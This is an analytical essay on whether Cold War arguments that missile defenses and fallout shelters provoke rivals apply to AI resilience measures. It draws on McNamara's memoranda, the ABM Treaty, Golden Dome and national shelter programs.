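# Does the Cold War case against missile defense and shelters apply to AI resilience?

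## What is being compared, and what was the Cold War worry?

During the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, from the late 1940s to about 1990, many American strategists came to believe that a country could endanger itself by protecting its own people. They were concerned about interceptors that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles and shelters that protect civilians from radioactive fallout. Although shelters cannot hurt anyone abroad and interceptors do nothing until someone else has fired, the strategists thought a rival might still respond to them. It might build more missiles, fire sooner in a crisis, or conclude that a government preparing for retaliation was planning an attack. In 1974 The Harvard Crimson's *Is Nuclear Strategy MAD?* summarized the doctrine as "Killing people is good, killing weapons is bad" and called this Orwellian, but conceded that it had served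 rather well, since there had been no nuclear war.

The provocation worry is that a defense can lead a rival to arm more, strike sooner or suspect a planned attack. It matters again because governments and companies are now building defenses against harm done with or by artificial intelligence (AI). If the Cold War argument applies to these too, a country that repairs its software faster or stocks more respirators could be making a rival more dangerous. Whether it applies depends on its details, because the argument requires more conditions than its slogans suggest.

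### What counts as AI resilience

AI resilience is a society's ability to withstand, limit and recover from harm done with or by AI, whatever its source. The harm may come from a hostile state or from a criminal gang that uses a language model to write attack code. It can also be accidental, as when an AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself) misreads an instruction and deletes a company's files.

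Most of the measures are ordinary. Software makers find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Public health agencies test patients and wastewater for unusual pathogens, and hospitals stock masks and respirators, in case someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon. Power and water companies keep a way to run their plants without automated systems. Cities and firms practice restoring services after a long outage.

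*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), from the research organization RAND, gives a detailed list of resilience measures. Jackson assumes that AI accidents will be routine, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that complex, tightly connected systems produce some accidents that no safety device can prevent. Jackson compares AI incidents to fires, which people can stop when small, and calls for firebreaks. A firm can cap the number of orders an agent may enter per hour, so that one mistake doesn't lead to thousands of purchases. It can also log what each agent does and cover AI failures in the same continuity plan as storms and power cuts. An infrastructure operator can keep manual controls working alongside the automation, though maintaining them costs money. An individual can keep a bank account that no agent can access. Jackson models this program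 partly on Cold War civil defense, which is another reason to ask whether it has the same drawbacks.

AI project hardening differs from resilience because it protects a state's AI program more than its public. It defends data centers, models and AI staff from attack. It bears on proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Both resilience and hardening can involve the same data center. Jackson counts data centers as critical infrastructure and wants their operators to be able to shut off one misbehaving AI system without cutting off every other customer. That measure is resilience because it protects people outside the data center from an AI system running inside it. Guards and air defenses around the same site would be hardening, since they would protect the systems inside from attack.

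### Missile defense, shelters and assured destruction

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system intercepts incoming long-range missiles. The American design of the mid-1960s, Nike-X, combined new radars with two types of nuclear-armed interceptor. The first, Spartan, was to fly more than 400 nautical miles and destroy warheads above the atmosphere. The second, Sprint, could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds and was to intercept whatever got past Spartan. Nobody in charge expected the system to stop every warhead. *Status of the Development of the Antiballistic Missile Systems*, a statement of February 1967, acknowledges that "the interceptors can always be avoided or outnumbered" by an enemy willing to pay for it.

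Civil defense means the shelters, evacuation plans and training that keep civilians alive in war. Interceptors and shelters depended on each other. An attacker facing the Nike-X missile defense system could explode warheads on the ground outside the defended cities and let the wind carry the fallout in. Robert McNamara, who ran the Defense Department from 1961 to 1968, therefore treated the two as one package. In December 1966, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* added about $800 million of extra fallout shelters to the price of any large antiballistic missile deployment. The package was meant for damage limitation, which is reducing the harm a nuclear enemy can do, either by defenses or by destroying its weapons first. Much of the trouble comes from that second method, because shelters and interceptors serve the same purpose as a surprise attack on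 the enemy's missiles and work better when combined with one.

McNamara thought American safety rested instead on assured destruction. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech in San Francisco, McNamara (1967) defined this as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker "even after absorbing a surprise first strike." Retaliation with the forces that survive is called a second strike. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missile launchers on submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. The part of this force on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. McNamara estimated that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, so the threat would still stand if four out of five failed to arrive.

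The Soviet Union had a large arsenal too. Mutual vulnerability means that each side can gravely harm the other and neither can prevent it. This arrangement does not depend on trust, because each government only has to believe that the other would rather not be destroyed.

Mutual vulnerability reverses the usual form of the security dilemma. Political scientist Robert Jervis explains the dilemma by noting that many of the steps states take for their own safety make other states less safe, whether or not they intend it. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, he argues that the danger grows when neither side can see how the other reads its behavior. Before nuclear weapons, the threatening steps included building bigger armies and mobilizing faster. Under mutual vulnerability, a missile submarine that can only retaliate does not threaten a rival that does not mean to attack, but defending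 one's own cities does, because it weakens the rival's ability to deter an attack.

This worry could persist even if neither side intended to strike first. McNamara told his San Francisco audience that the United States had to plan against "a worst plausible case". He did not think the Soviet Union was trying to acquire a first-strike capability, by which he meant the power to wipe out the other side's retaliatory forces. But he called the question irrelevant, because the United States would keep its own retaliatory forces strong whatever Soviet leaders intended. A Soviet planner who followed the same rule would not have relied on American assurances.

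### More missiles

The best documented part of the provocation worry is the argument that a rival will build more weapons until it poses the same threat as before, because McNamara had to make that argument to President Lyndon Johnson. On December 6, 1966, Johnson met McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, in Austin, Texas, to settle the defense budget. The Chiefs wanted Nike-X around 25 cities, at a cost of about $10 billion over ten years. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, said it might save 30 to 50 million lives.

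McNamara answered with an example in which the United States built the $10 billion system, the Soviet Union did nothing about it, and the United States then struck first. The Soviet Union would lose 70 million people and the United States 15 million. Soviet leaders could not accept this, because their security depended on being able to retaliate against such an attack. They would have to add missiles until they could again kill about 80 million Americans, and the United States would have to respond with more interceptors and missiles. After two decades and perhaps $40 billion on each side, McNamara said, neither country would be better off than when it started.

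The 70 million and the 15 million appear in *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), a transcription on a private website. The State Department's own edition, the Office of the Historian's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966), prints the 80 million but has a gap at that point, where two lines are still classified. McNamara's memorandum of the same month confirms both American figures. Its table of the deaths he expected in an all-out war in 1976 gives 15 million Americans for a $10 billion system, no Soviet reaction and an American first strike. It gives 80 million for the same war without any ABM system, which explains where the target for Soviet rebuilding came from. The table's figures for Soviet deaths are also still classified, so the 70 million rests on the private transcription alone. The argument would still hold if that number were different, provided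 it was far above 15 million.

The memorandum goes further than the example, because it also covers a heavier system and the results after a Soviet response. These are the American deaths it projects, in millions:

| American program | Soviets strike first, no Soviet buildup | US strikes first, no Soviet buildup | Soviets strike first, after a buildup | US strikes first, after a buildup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
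| No city defense | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| About $10 billion, 25 cities | 15 | 15 | 90 | 75 |
| About $20 billion, 50 cities | 10 | 5 | 75 | 70 |

McNamara assumed the Soviet Union would add 200 mobile missiles in response to the lighter system and 650 in response to the heavier one. He thought the size of the Soviet response would depend on the case of an American first strike, because the Soviet Union would then have only its surviving missiles to retaliate with. If Soviet planners judged that a projected 15 million or 5 million American dead were too few to deter Washington, they would build more missiles.

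McNamara concluded that city defense would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense". That seems fair for the lighter system, which would cut deaths from 100 million to 90 million for $10 billion. But it is a strange description of the heavier system, which would still save 25 million people in a Soviet first strike even after the Soviet buildup. His conclusion makes sense only if the measure is whether the country survives as a functioning society. The Chiefs instead thought that saving some lives was worth the money.

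His estimates of what the Soviet reply would cost are also less one-sided than his conclusion. The more Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill to deter an attack, the more they would have had to spend relative to the United States. If a threat to kill 22 million was enough, they could offset the American system by spending one dollar for every four that the United States spent. For 44 million, the two sides would spend equally, and for 66 million, the Soviet Union would have to outspend the United States by about two thirds. The estimates don't extend to the 80 million that McNamara mentioned in Austin.

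No one in the room disputed that a successful shield would be good if the Soviets did not react. President Johnson asked McNamara whether the country would be better off in that case, and McNamara said yes, but he found it "inconceivable" that they would not react. Wheeler replied that nobody could predict the Soviet response with confidence, and that a buildup would drain Soviet resources and leave Soviet planners unsure which targets they could still hit. When General Harold Johnson of the Army suggested that there were limits on what the Soviets could do, McNamara cited an Air Force study and an intelligence estimate. He said that, according to both, the Soviet Union would have to react. The State Department's editors could not identify either document. The disagreement was about how the Soviets would behave, and McNamara was much more confident in his forecast than a reader can be from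 the surviving evidence.

### A reason to fire first

An arms race costs money and raises tension over years, but another part of the worry was about the hours or days of a crisis. Jervis describes this problem as what Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of nuclear strategy, called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Two governments may both prefer peace, but if striking first brings a large advantage and war looks likely, each has to consider that it may be attacked if it doesn't attack first. Each side's precautions then look to the other like the start of an attack.

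A leaky defense can make this worse. In a made-up example, a country has enough interceptors to stop 200 warheads, and its rival has 1,000. If the rival fires first, 800 warheads get through. If the defended country fires first and destroys 800 warheads on the ground, its interceptors can stop the remaining 200. Without interceptors, those 200 would have landed, and the prospect of that might have deterred the attack. So a defense that does little against a full assault can be very useful against the retaliation that follows a surprise attack. The rival can work this out too. In a crisis, it has a reason to launch at once, because if it waits, perhaps none of its warheads will get through.

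McNamara's table gives this reasoning only partial support. With the $20 billion system and no Soviet buildup, 10 million Americans die if the Soviets strike first and 5 million if the United States does, so going first halves the American toll. For the Soviet side, waiting halves the damage it can inflict. With the $10 billion system, however, the toll is 15 million either way. And with no defense at all, an American first strike saves 20 million American lives, far more than it saves under either system. Counted in lives, city defense shrinks the American reward for going first. (McNamara also warned that small changes in the pattern of attack would move all these figures a good deal.)

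The defense reduces the deaths a president would expect from a successful first strike. A president who expects 80 million deaths has strong reason to keep hoping for peace, but one who expects 5 million, and is convinced that war is coming anyway, might strike first. This danger depends on how leaders would think in a situation that none has faced, and McNamara's case in Austin did not rely on it.

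Jervis also points out that arms control writers seldom compared this danger with other causes of war. Deterrence theory, which many of them helped develop, holds that wars also begin when a threat is too weak to be believed. A threat is easier to believe when the state making it can protect its own population. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, and on this view its promise would have been more credible if it had some protection than if it would lose 100 million people by keeping its word. Few of the early arms control writers were willing to say outright that the United States was better off when Soviet forces were hard to destroy, though their theory suggested this.

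### A sign of an attack to come

A defense may also alarm a rival by seeming to reveal its owner's plans. If a country builds shelters, a rival that does not intend to attack first may wonder why the country expects to be bombed, and may suspect that it is planning something that would provoke an attack. The rival can draw this inference even if the defense would not work, as long as it thinks the country believes it would.

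Soviet officials did express the fear in roughly these terms. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr 2000), a history drawn from declassified papers, reports that the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, reviewed his government's thinking about even a limited missile defense at the arms control talks of November 1969. He said the other side could come to feel that "such a thin system could evolve into a system facilitating a first strike." A negotiator who wants limits on the other side's interceptors has reason to call them frightening, and the Soviet Union had earlier justified its own ABM system around Moscow as a humane measure. Still, the fear that a limited system would grow had some basis. Cyrus Vance, McNamara's deputy, told the president in Austin that a 25-city system would grow because the places left out would press Congress for the full $20 billion version.

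Wheeler drew the opposite inference from the same hardware. He wanted to build Nike-X partly "to demonstrate that we are not first-strike minded." He argued that a country that bought only missiles and no protection would look as though it cared only about offense. This has some merit, since a state that plans to strike first and win might well put its money into weapons. But Wheeler had begun his briefing by listing the harms that the Soviet missile and defense programs could do to the United States, including that they might "reduce our first-strike capability". A Soviet official who had read the notes would not have been very reassured by Wheeler's argument.

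A defense alone, then, reveals little about its owner's intentions, so a rival judges them from the owner's other weapons and from its own fears. Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, urged the White House to remember how much the Soviets felt "under the gun", in a comment quoted in the Office of the Historian's summary of these papers.

### Cities and silos

People who opposed defending cities against missiles often accepted defending the country's own missiles. McNamara advised against defending cities, but in the same memorandum he recommended a light ABM system, costing about $4 billion, partly to protect Minuteman silos. In March 1969 Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that a move toward defending cities could set off a costly arms race, but Burr reports that Kissinger regarded the defense of Minuteman as a justifiable insurance policy.

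The reasoning follows from assured destruction. Interceptors around a silo preserve the owner's second strike without lowering the number of people the rival can kill in retaliation, because the cities are still exposed. A rival that has no plan to attack first therefore loses nothing. The owner also has less reason to fire its missiles early in a crisis, because it expects them to survive. Interceptors around a city leave the rival's missiles intact but take away its ability to retaliate against the people there, which it relies on to deter an attack.

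McNamara expected the light system to help many more Minuteman missiles survive a Soviet attack in their silos. Under the strongest threat that American intelligence projected for mid-1974, he expected about 470 to survive without any defense and 730 with the light system. Under a much worse threat, which he treated as possible but unlikely, the number of survivors rose from 90 to 280.

The distinction was less clear in practice. The light system used the same Spartan interceptors and some of the same radars as the city defense, and it covered the whole country. As a by-product, it would have cut American deaths after an American first strike in 1974 from 80 million to 65 million. McNamara thought the Soviets could cancel that gain at low cost, and perhaps they could. But a Soviet analyst counting radars and interceptors would have seen much of the city defense already in place. Silo defense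 was harmless only as long as it did little to weaken Soviet retaliation, and the next budget could change that.

### What the worry needs

The worry about provoking a rival applies to a defense when four conditions hold together. If any of them is missing, as with missile silos, the rival has much less to fear.

The rival must rely on retaliation for its own safety. McNamara assumed that the Soviet Union had "essentially the same requirement" for assured destruction as the United States, and the rest of his memorandum follows from that assumption. A state that doesn't rely on threatening its neighbor's people has no reason to object when they become better protected. Reliance also comes in degrees. If Soviet leaders would have settled for a threat of 22 million deaths, they had far less retaliatory power to restore than if they wanted to threaten 80 million.

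The rival must also believe that the defense could blunt that retaliation. Nike-X was years from a full test, and McNamara's figures assumed that it would work very well. He expected the Soviets to react to those figures anyway, because cautious planners assume that the enemy's equipment will work. His own department had done the same. He told Johnson that Soviet defenses were "not worth a damn", yet the United States had spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on devices to get its missiles past them, and he admitted in Austin that it had overreacted. But even a cautious planner has no reason to fear a flood barrier, which saves lives but cannot stop a warhead. The closest thing to an exception is a well-publicized evacuation drill, which might make a rival fear a planned attack even if the drill would save hardly anybody.

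The Cold War worry applies only if the owner of the defenses can also attack. McNamara's calculation depends on the case in which the United States strikes first, and that case has no counterpart for a country with good shelters and no missiles. Such a country could become quite safe without making anyone else less so. The condition is weaker than it looks, because some states use their weapons to extract concessions as well as to prevent attack, and they would resent even a peaceful neighbor's shelters. They would lose bargaining power, but they would not need to fear for their survival.

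Finally, the rival has to notice the defense and see it as relevant to its own weapons. Large radars and rows of launchers are hard to hide, but their purpose can be unclear. In the mid-1960s American intelligence analysts watched the Soviet Union build a second defensive system, which they called Tallinn, and could not agree whether it was meant to stop aircraft, missiles or both. The Office of the Historian recounts that the Joint Chiefs cited the intelligence on Tallinn as proof of hostile intent and as a reason to build Nike-X. Later evidence showed that the system was weak and posed no major threat to American retaliation.

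## Did nuclear-era defenses in fact provoke rivals?

McNamara predicted that the Soviet Union would answer an American missile shield with more missiles. His prediction was never fully tested, because the United States did not build the shield. The Soviet Union did build a small one around Moscow, so Western planners had to decide how to respond to a rival's missile defense, as McNamara had imagined Soviet planners doing.

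### Moscow's interceptors and Western warheads

By the early 1970s the Moscow system had 64 launchers, enough to intercept only a small share of the American warheads aimed at the Soviet Union. American officials knew it was weak. In December 1965 Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff summarized the intelligence on Soviet missile defenses and saw no realistic threat to the United States. But "this isn't to say you shouldn't still be scared," he added in the memorandum, which the Office of the Historian quotes.

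American officials presented the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV) as the main answer to Soviet defenses. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and sends each to its own target, so a defender runs out of interceptors sooner. The Minuteman III, with three warheads, entered service in 1970, and the submarine-launched Poseidon, with about ten, followed in 1971. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled in the first half of the 1970s, while the number of missiles hardly changed.

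The Moscow system was only part of the reason for the American MIRV program, though the episode resembles McNamara's prediction with the countries swapped. The political scientist Ted Greenwood traced the program's origins in *Making the MIRV* (1975) and found several motives. Engineers had begun work before anyone in Washington knew much about Soviet interceptors. The Air Force wanted to hit more targets, and McNamara liked a weapon that helped him refuse requests for more missiles. The United States also kept installing MIRVs after a 1972 treaty ruled out a nationwide Soviet defense, which suggests that Soviet defenses were not the only cause.

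Britain's response to the interceptors around Moscow is better evidence. Its deterrent was a handful of submarines with 16 Polaris missiles each, and at times only one submarine was on patrol. British governments wanted that one submarine to be able to destroy Moscow. In a secret program called Chevaline, they refitted the missiles with decoys and hardened warheads. The program had cost about £1 billion by the time ministers disclosed it in 1980. To make room for the decoys, they cut each missile's warheads from three to two. A government that wanted to cover more targets would not have made that trade, so Chevaline is hard to explain except as a response to the interceptors.

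The United States could have overwhelmed 64 interceptors with the forces it already had, but Britain could not be sure of doing so. A defense seems to have the greatest effect on the rival with the fewest weapons.

### The treaty and the buildup that followed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended areas each, one around the national capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in either. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country. The treaty also banned defending the whole national territory and basing interceptor systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow system. The United States chose a silo field in North Dakota, but Congress voted to close that site soon after it opened in 1975.

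Thomas Schelling thought the ABM Treaty rested on an idea the Soviets had learned from Americans. In the foreword to *Strategic Stability*, edited by Colby and Gerson (2013), he recalls that McNamara persuaded the Soviets that missile defenses were "complementary to pre-emptive attack". If Schelling is right, not every nuclear power came to fear defenses on its own. Soviet officials had, after all, called their own interceptors humane. They also had a more ordinary motive for signing, since the treaty limited American missile defense technology, which they had reason to think was ahead of theirs.

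The Soviet Union went from somewhat more than 2,000 strategic warheads in 1972 to around 10,000 in the late 1980s, even though a treaty had nearly abolished missile defenses. If defenses had been driving the arms race, the treaty should have slowed it. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but let both countries put more warheads on each missile, and both did. The buildup might have been larger still without the treaty, but there were clearly other reasons for the arsenals to grow.

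### Russia after 2002

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Given the timing, Russia was almost certainly responding to the withdrawal. But START II had never come into force, and Russia's total of deployed strategic warheads kept falling for years afterward as it retired old missiles and new treaties set lower limits.

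Putin's account had changed by March 2018, when he presented several unusual weapons to the Russian parliament. They included a glider that maneuvers toward its target at hypersonic speed, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine and a nuclear-powered torpedo able to cross an ocean. Lamb and Grego (2026) point out in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that Putin described new delivery systems as a direct response to the American withdrawal. The designs partly support his claim. Russia's missiles need about half an hour to reach their targets, so a torpedo that takes many hours is an odd choice unless Russia worries that a defense might one day stop those missiles.

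The dates support him less well. Soviet engineers began work on a glider of this kind in the 1980s in response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's research program for a missile shield. So the glider probably is a reaction to an American defense, but to an earlier one that was never built. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, uses Soviet documents to study that earlier reaction. He finds that Moscow did start new research programs, but that Soviet experts soon concluded fairly simple countermeasures would be enough. The prospect of a shield more clearly affected which weapons the Soviet Union developed than how many it had.

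### Golden Dome

The United States is now attempting the largest missile defense since Reagan's. President Donald Trump ordered the program, called Golden Dome for America, in January 2025, and it is supposed to stop missiles launched by any adversary, including Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described a narrower first stage in September 2026. This stage, due by 2028, would link existing equipment to defend against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

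The most contested component is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which could hit missiles soon after launch. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests for it by August 2026, and flight tests begin in 2027. The program's cost and funding are both uncertain. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system able to carry out all of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty. The Pentagon has refused the CBO's requests for briefings that could narrow the gap. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), Senate appropriators complained in November that the Pentagon was relying too heavily on one-time money. Guetlein had warned in August that the funding dispute put the program at risk.

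Russia and China objected to Golden Dome before it was built. In the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), issued on May 8, they called the program "deeply destabilizing". They objected to its pairing with long-range precision weapons and with plans to destroy missiles before launch. They argued that a country with both missile defenses and such strike capabilities could attack first and then use its defenses against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". McNamara described the same calculation to President Johnson in 1966, but here the United States is the country accused of making it. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, reads the statement as a charge that the United States is deliberately acquiring a first-strike capability.

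Russia and China have kept objecting to Golden Dome. After Xi Jinping received Putin in May 2026, the two governments again said the plans threatened strategic stability (Reuters, *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*, 2026). In August Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, said the program included offensive strike capabilities, whatever Washington called it (RIA Novosti, *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"*, 2026). The objection has not prevented talks. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Sputnik, *Russia, China, US to Hold Dialogue on Reducing Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Croucher was unimpressed and noted that the declaration's line about nuclear war repeated a vow Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made in 1985 (*Trump,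 Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

A government gives up almost nothing by protesting. Russia still runs interceptors around Moscow, and China has tested its own, so neither objects to missile defense as such. Their statements show that both governments find the first-strike argument useful in public, but they are weaker evidence of what their planners believe.

Lamb and Grego expect even an ineffective defense with a huge budget to lead rivals to add warheads and find new ways around it, because they think rivals react to what a defense might become as well as to what it can do today. Russia could add warheads to its existing missiles quickly, because the last treaty limiting them, New START, expired in February 2026. The argument is plausible, and Chevaline and the glider fit it, but it is hard to disprove, because almost any buildup can count as a reaction if a rival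 may be responding to a defense that it only predicts.

### What set off China's buildup?

China is the hardest modern case because both sides can cite it as evidence. In 2001 it had about 20 single-warhead missiles able to reach the United States. In *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Glaser and Fetter (2001) warned that even a limited American defense would challenge a force that small. They advised American leaders to expect a Chinese buildup, accept it, and persuade the public that it met China's security needs and did not reflect hostile aims. The United States then built a limited defense, which grew to 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. By 2025 China had about 600 nuclear warheads of all ranges and had dug several hundred new silos.

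Ellis (2025), in *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy*, argues that this growth is far out of proportion to "restrained and modest" American defenses, so Beijing must have other motives. Ellis suggests that it wants the weapons to coerce its neighbors and keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. The point about scale is persuasive, because if operators fired four interceptors at each incoming warhead, 44 interceptors could deal with 11 warheads. That would matter a great deal to a country with 20 missiles, some of them already destroyed on the ground, but very little to one with several hundred.

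China could have restored its old ability to retaliate with a much smaller program, so missile defense can't explain most of the buildup unless Chinese planners were preparing for a far bigger American system. They may have been, since Chinese officials have long complained that American defenses threaten their deterrent, and Golden Dome shows they had reason to worry that those defenses would grow. But the silo fields appeared in satellite images in 2021, years before Trump ordered Golden Dome. China may also have built the silos partly because American offensive missiles are so accurate, which gives it a reason to have more missiles with or without American defenses.

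Ellis weakens the case by adding that American restraint gave Beijing an incentive to expand. There is no more direct evidence for this than for the claim that American defenses gave Beijing that incentive.

### The case for defending people anyway

People who rejected mutual vulnerability disputed the history, but they also had a moral objection. In 1969, as Congress debated whether to deploy interceptors, Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a research organization, argued in *The Case for Missile Defense* that a government's first duty was to keep its own people alive. He thought it should not adopt a strategy that, if deterrence failed, left it able only to kill an enormous number of foreigners in return. He later popularized the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, as a term of ridicule. The physicist Freeman Dyson also argued for missile defense in 1969 and, like Brennan,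 wanted both superpowers to shift their effort from offense toward protection.

The strongest argument for defenses is that a partial defense would save some people if deterrence failed. Mutual vulnerability has to prevent nuclear war every time, through accidents, false alarms and bad leaders, for as long as the weapons exist. The absence of a nuclear war so far is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the next hundred years.

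McNamara had expected cautious Soviet planners to respond to an American defense by building more missiles, but advocates of defense thought caution would restrain them. Holmes (1987), in *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense*, expected the Soviets to hold back in a crisis because a defense that protected American missiles and command posts would leave them unable to calculate what a first strike would achieve. Holmes cited an estimate that they would need more than four times as many warheads to beat a defense that stopped 90 percent of incoming warheads, and thought they would balk at the cost. Nobody has built such a defense, so the estimate mostly shows how much this argument depends on how well the interceptors work.

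The most careful recent version comes from Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official who co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank that also published Ellis's paper. In *Deterrence Via Mutual Vulnerability* (2022), Payne observes that countries can be more or less vulnerable. Russia and China, he argues, now threaten small nuclear strikes to frighten the United States out of helping its allies. A defense able to stop a few warheads would undermine such a threat even if it could not stop a thousand. Russia could not restore the small threat by adding warheads, because it would then need a large attack to get through, and American retaliation already deters large attacks.

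This is a good answer to the charge that a limited defense is futile, but it does not show that rivals won't react. Payne concedes that they "could indeed respond" by building more weapons. The dispute is then over whether the reaction matters. An American government might reasonably accept a larger Russian arsenal in exchange for more credible alliances. A Russian official who had counted on the small threat would object to losing it, however peaceful the motive for the defense.

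### Wohlstetter against the arms race

Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist whose work in the 1950s had first made the survival of retaliatory forces a central concern, made the broadest attack on McNamara's reasoning. McNamara had argued in San Francisco that an "action-reaction phenomenon" fueled the arms race, in which each side overestimated the other, built too much, and gave its rival a reason to do the same. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Wohlstetter checked this against the forecasts of Soviet forces that defense secretaries had given Congress during the 1960s. The Soviets usually ended up with more than even the high estimate. Because the United States had underestimated Soviet forces, and its own spending on strategic forces had fallen well below its earlier peak, he doubted that the two countries were in an arms race.

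The Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force between 1965 and 1972, even though the United States had no working missile defense. It went from a little over 200 intercontinental missiles to about 1,500. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had expected it to add 200 to 650 if the United States defended its cities.

McNamara's defenders have two replies. The first is that the period Wohlstetter studied favors his thesis. In the late 1950s, American officials greatly overestimated Soviet missile production, and the United States built its own large force partly because of that mistake, as McNamara said in 1967. On this view, the Soviet buildup Wohlstetter described was partly a delayed reaction to American missiles. The second reply is that defenses may be a special case, since American officials overreacted to Soviet interceptors while underestimating Soviet missiles.

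Both replies seem right, but they support a narrower claim than McNamara's. Wohlstetter showed that arsenals do not rise and fall in step, and that a government that gives up its defenses should not expect its rival to stop building, but he did not show that defenses have no effect. Defenses visibly affected decoys, multiple warheads and the British deterrent. They had less effect on the overall size of the largest arsenals, which governments also built for prestige, to cover targets and to match the other side's missiles.

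### Soviet shelters

In the dispute over shelters, the United States was the worried side. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had a large civil defense organization, and some Americans concluded that it was preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, argued in *Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente* (1976) that the Soviets might evacuate their cities and hold their losses to a few percent of the population. He feared that a country able to do this could force a country without that ability to back down.

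The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) examined the program in *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978). It found more than 100,000 full-time staff and blast shelters for about 110,000 leaders. Ordinary people had much less. The agency thought the shelters could hold perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the urban population, including essential workers. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from moving people out of the cities, and the outcome depended on how much time they had:

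| Time to prepare | Soviet casualties the CIA expected |
|---|---|
| A few hours or less | Well over 100 million |
| Two to three days | Less than half as many |
| A week or more | The low tens of millions |

Even the best case was a catastrophe, and the CIA did not think these civil defense preparations would make Soviet leaders more willing to risk nuclear war. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reached a similar judgment the same year in *An Analysis of Civil Defense in Nuclear War*. It agreed that evacuation could save many lives, but noted that the United States could reduce the gain by targeting the places where evacuees had gathered. It did not think the program upset the strategic balance. A long evacuation would give the United States days to disperse its bombers and send more submarines to sea.

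American governments reacted to the Soviet shelter program mainly by trying to copy it. President Jimmy Carter approved more planning for evacuation in 1978. In 1982 Reagan's administration proposed spending $4.2 billion on civil defense over seven years, but Congress provided much less, many towns refused to take part, and the plan faded. Neither administration appears to have bought missiles or warheads in response to the Soviet shelters.

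Bunkers for Soviet leaders were another matter. Carter's nuclear targeting directive of 1980 put more weight on the Soviet leadership and its command posts, and the United States kept a nine-megaton bomb in its stockpile largely to threaten deeply buried ones. In 1997 it replaced that bomb with one that burrows into the ground before it explodes. So the shelters that did affect American forces protected the people who would run a war. (The United States had considered a deep command center of its own under Washington, at a cost of $310 million, but the Office of the Historian describes the project as virtually dead by 1966.)

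American shelters seem to have influenced Soviet forces even less. President John F. Kennedy promoted fallout shelters during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and officials stocked basements across the country. But the usual accounts attribute the Soviet missile buildup to the American lead in missiles and the humiliation of the Cuban crisis in 1962, and barely mention shelters.

In the early 1980s the KGB ran a worldwide effort, known as RYAN, to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Moscow told its officers to locate civil defense shelters, watch for signs of evacuation and monitor blood donation. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1991). They are the best evidence that a rival might read protection as a sign of attack. But the officers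 were looking for sudden activity, and a shelter that had been stocked since 1962 was no sign that an attack was imminent.

### Shelters without missiles

The largest shelter programs relative to population belong to countries that never had nuclear weapons, and no nuclear superpower came close to matching their coverage. Switzerland has required shelter space in new buildings since the 1960s and has about nine million places, roughly one for each resident. Finland has about 4.8 million places for 5.6 million people, or 0.86 per person, and Sweden has about 7 million for 10.6 million, or 0.66.

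There is no known case of the Soviet Union adding a weapon or threatening a neighbor because of these shelters, and there is little trace of any Soviet protest against them. The lack of recorded protest is informative in Finland's case, because the Soviet Union readily complained to the Finnish government and could have complained about its shelters at any time. In October 1961, for example, it demanded military consultations with Finland on the ground that West Germany was becoming a threat.

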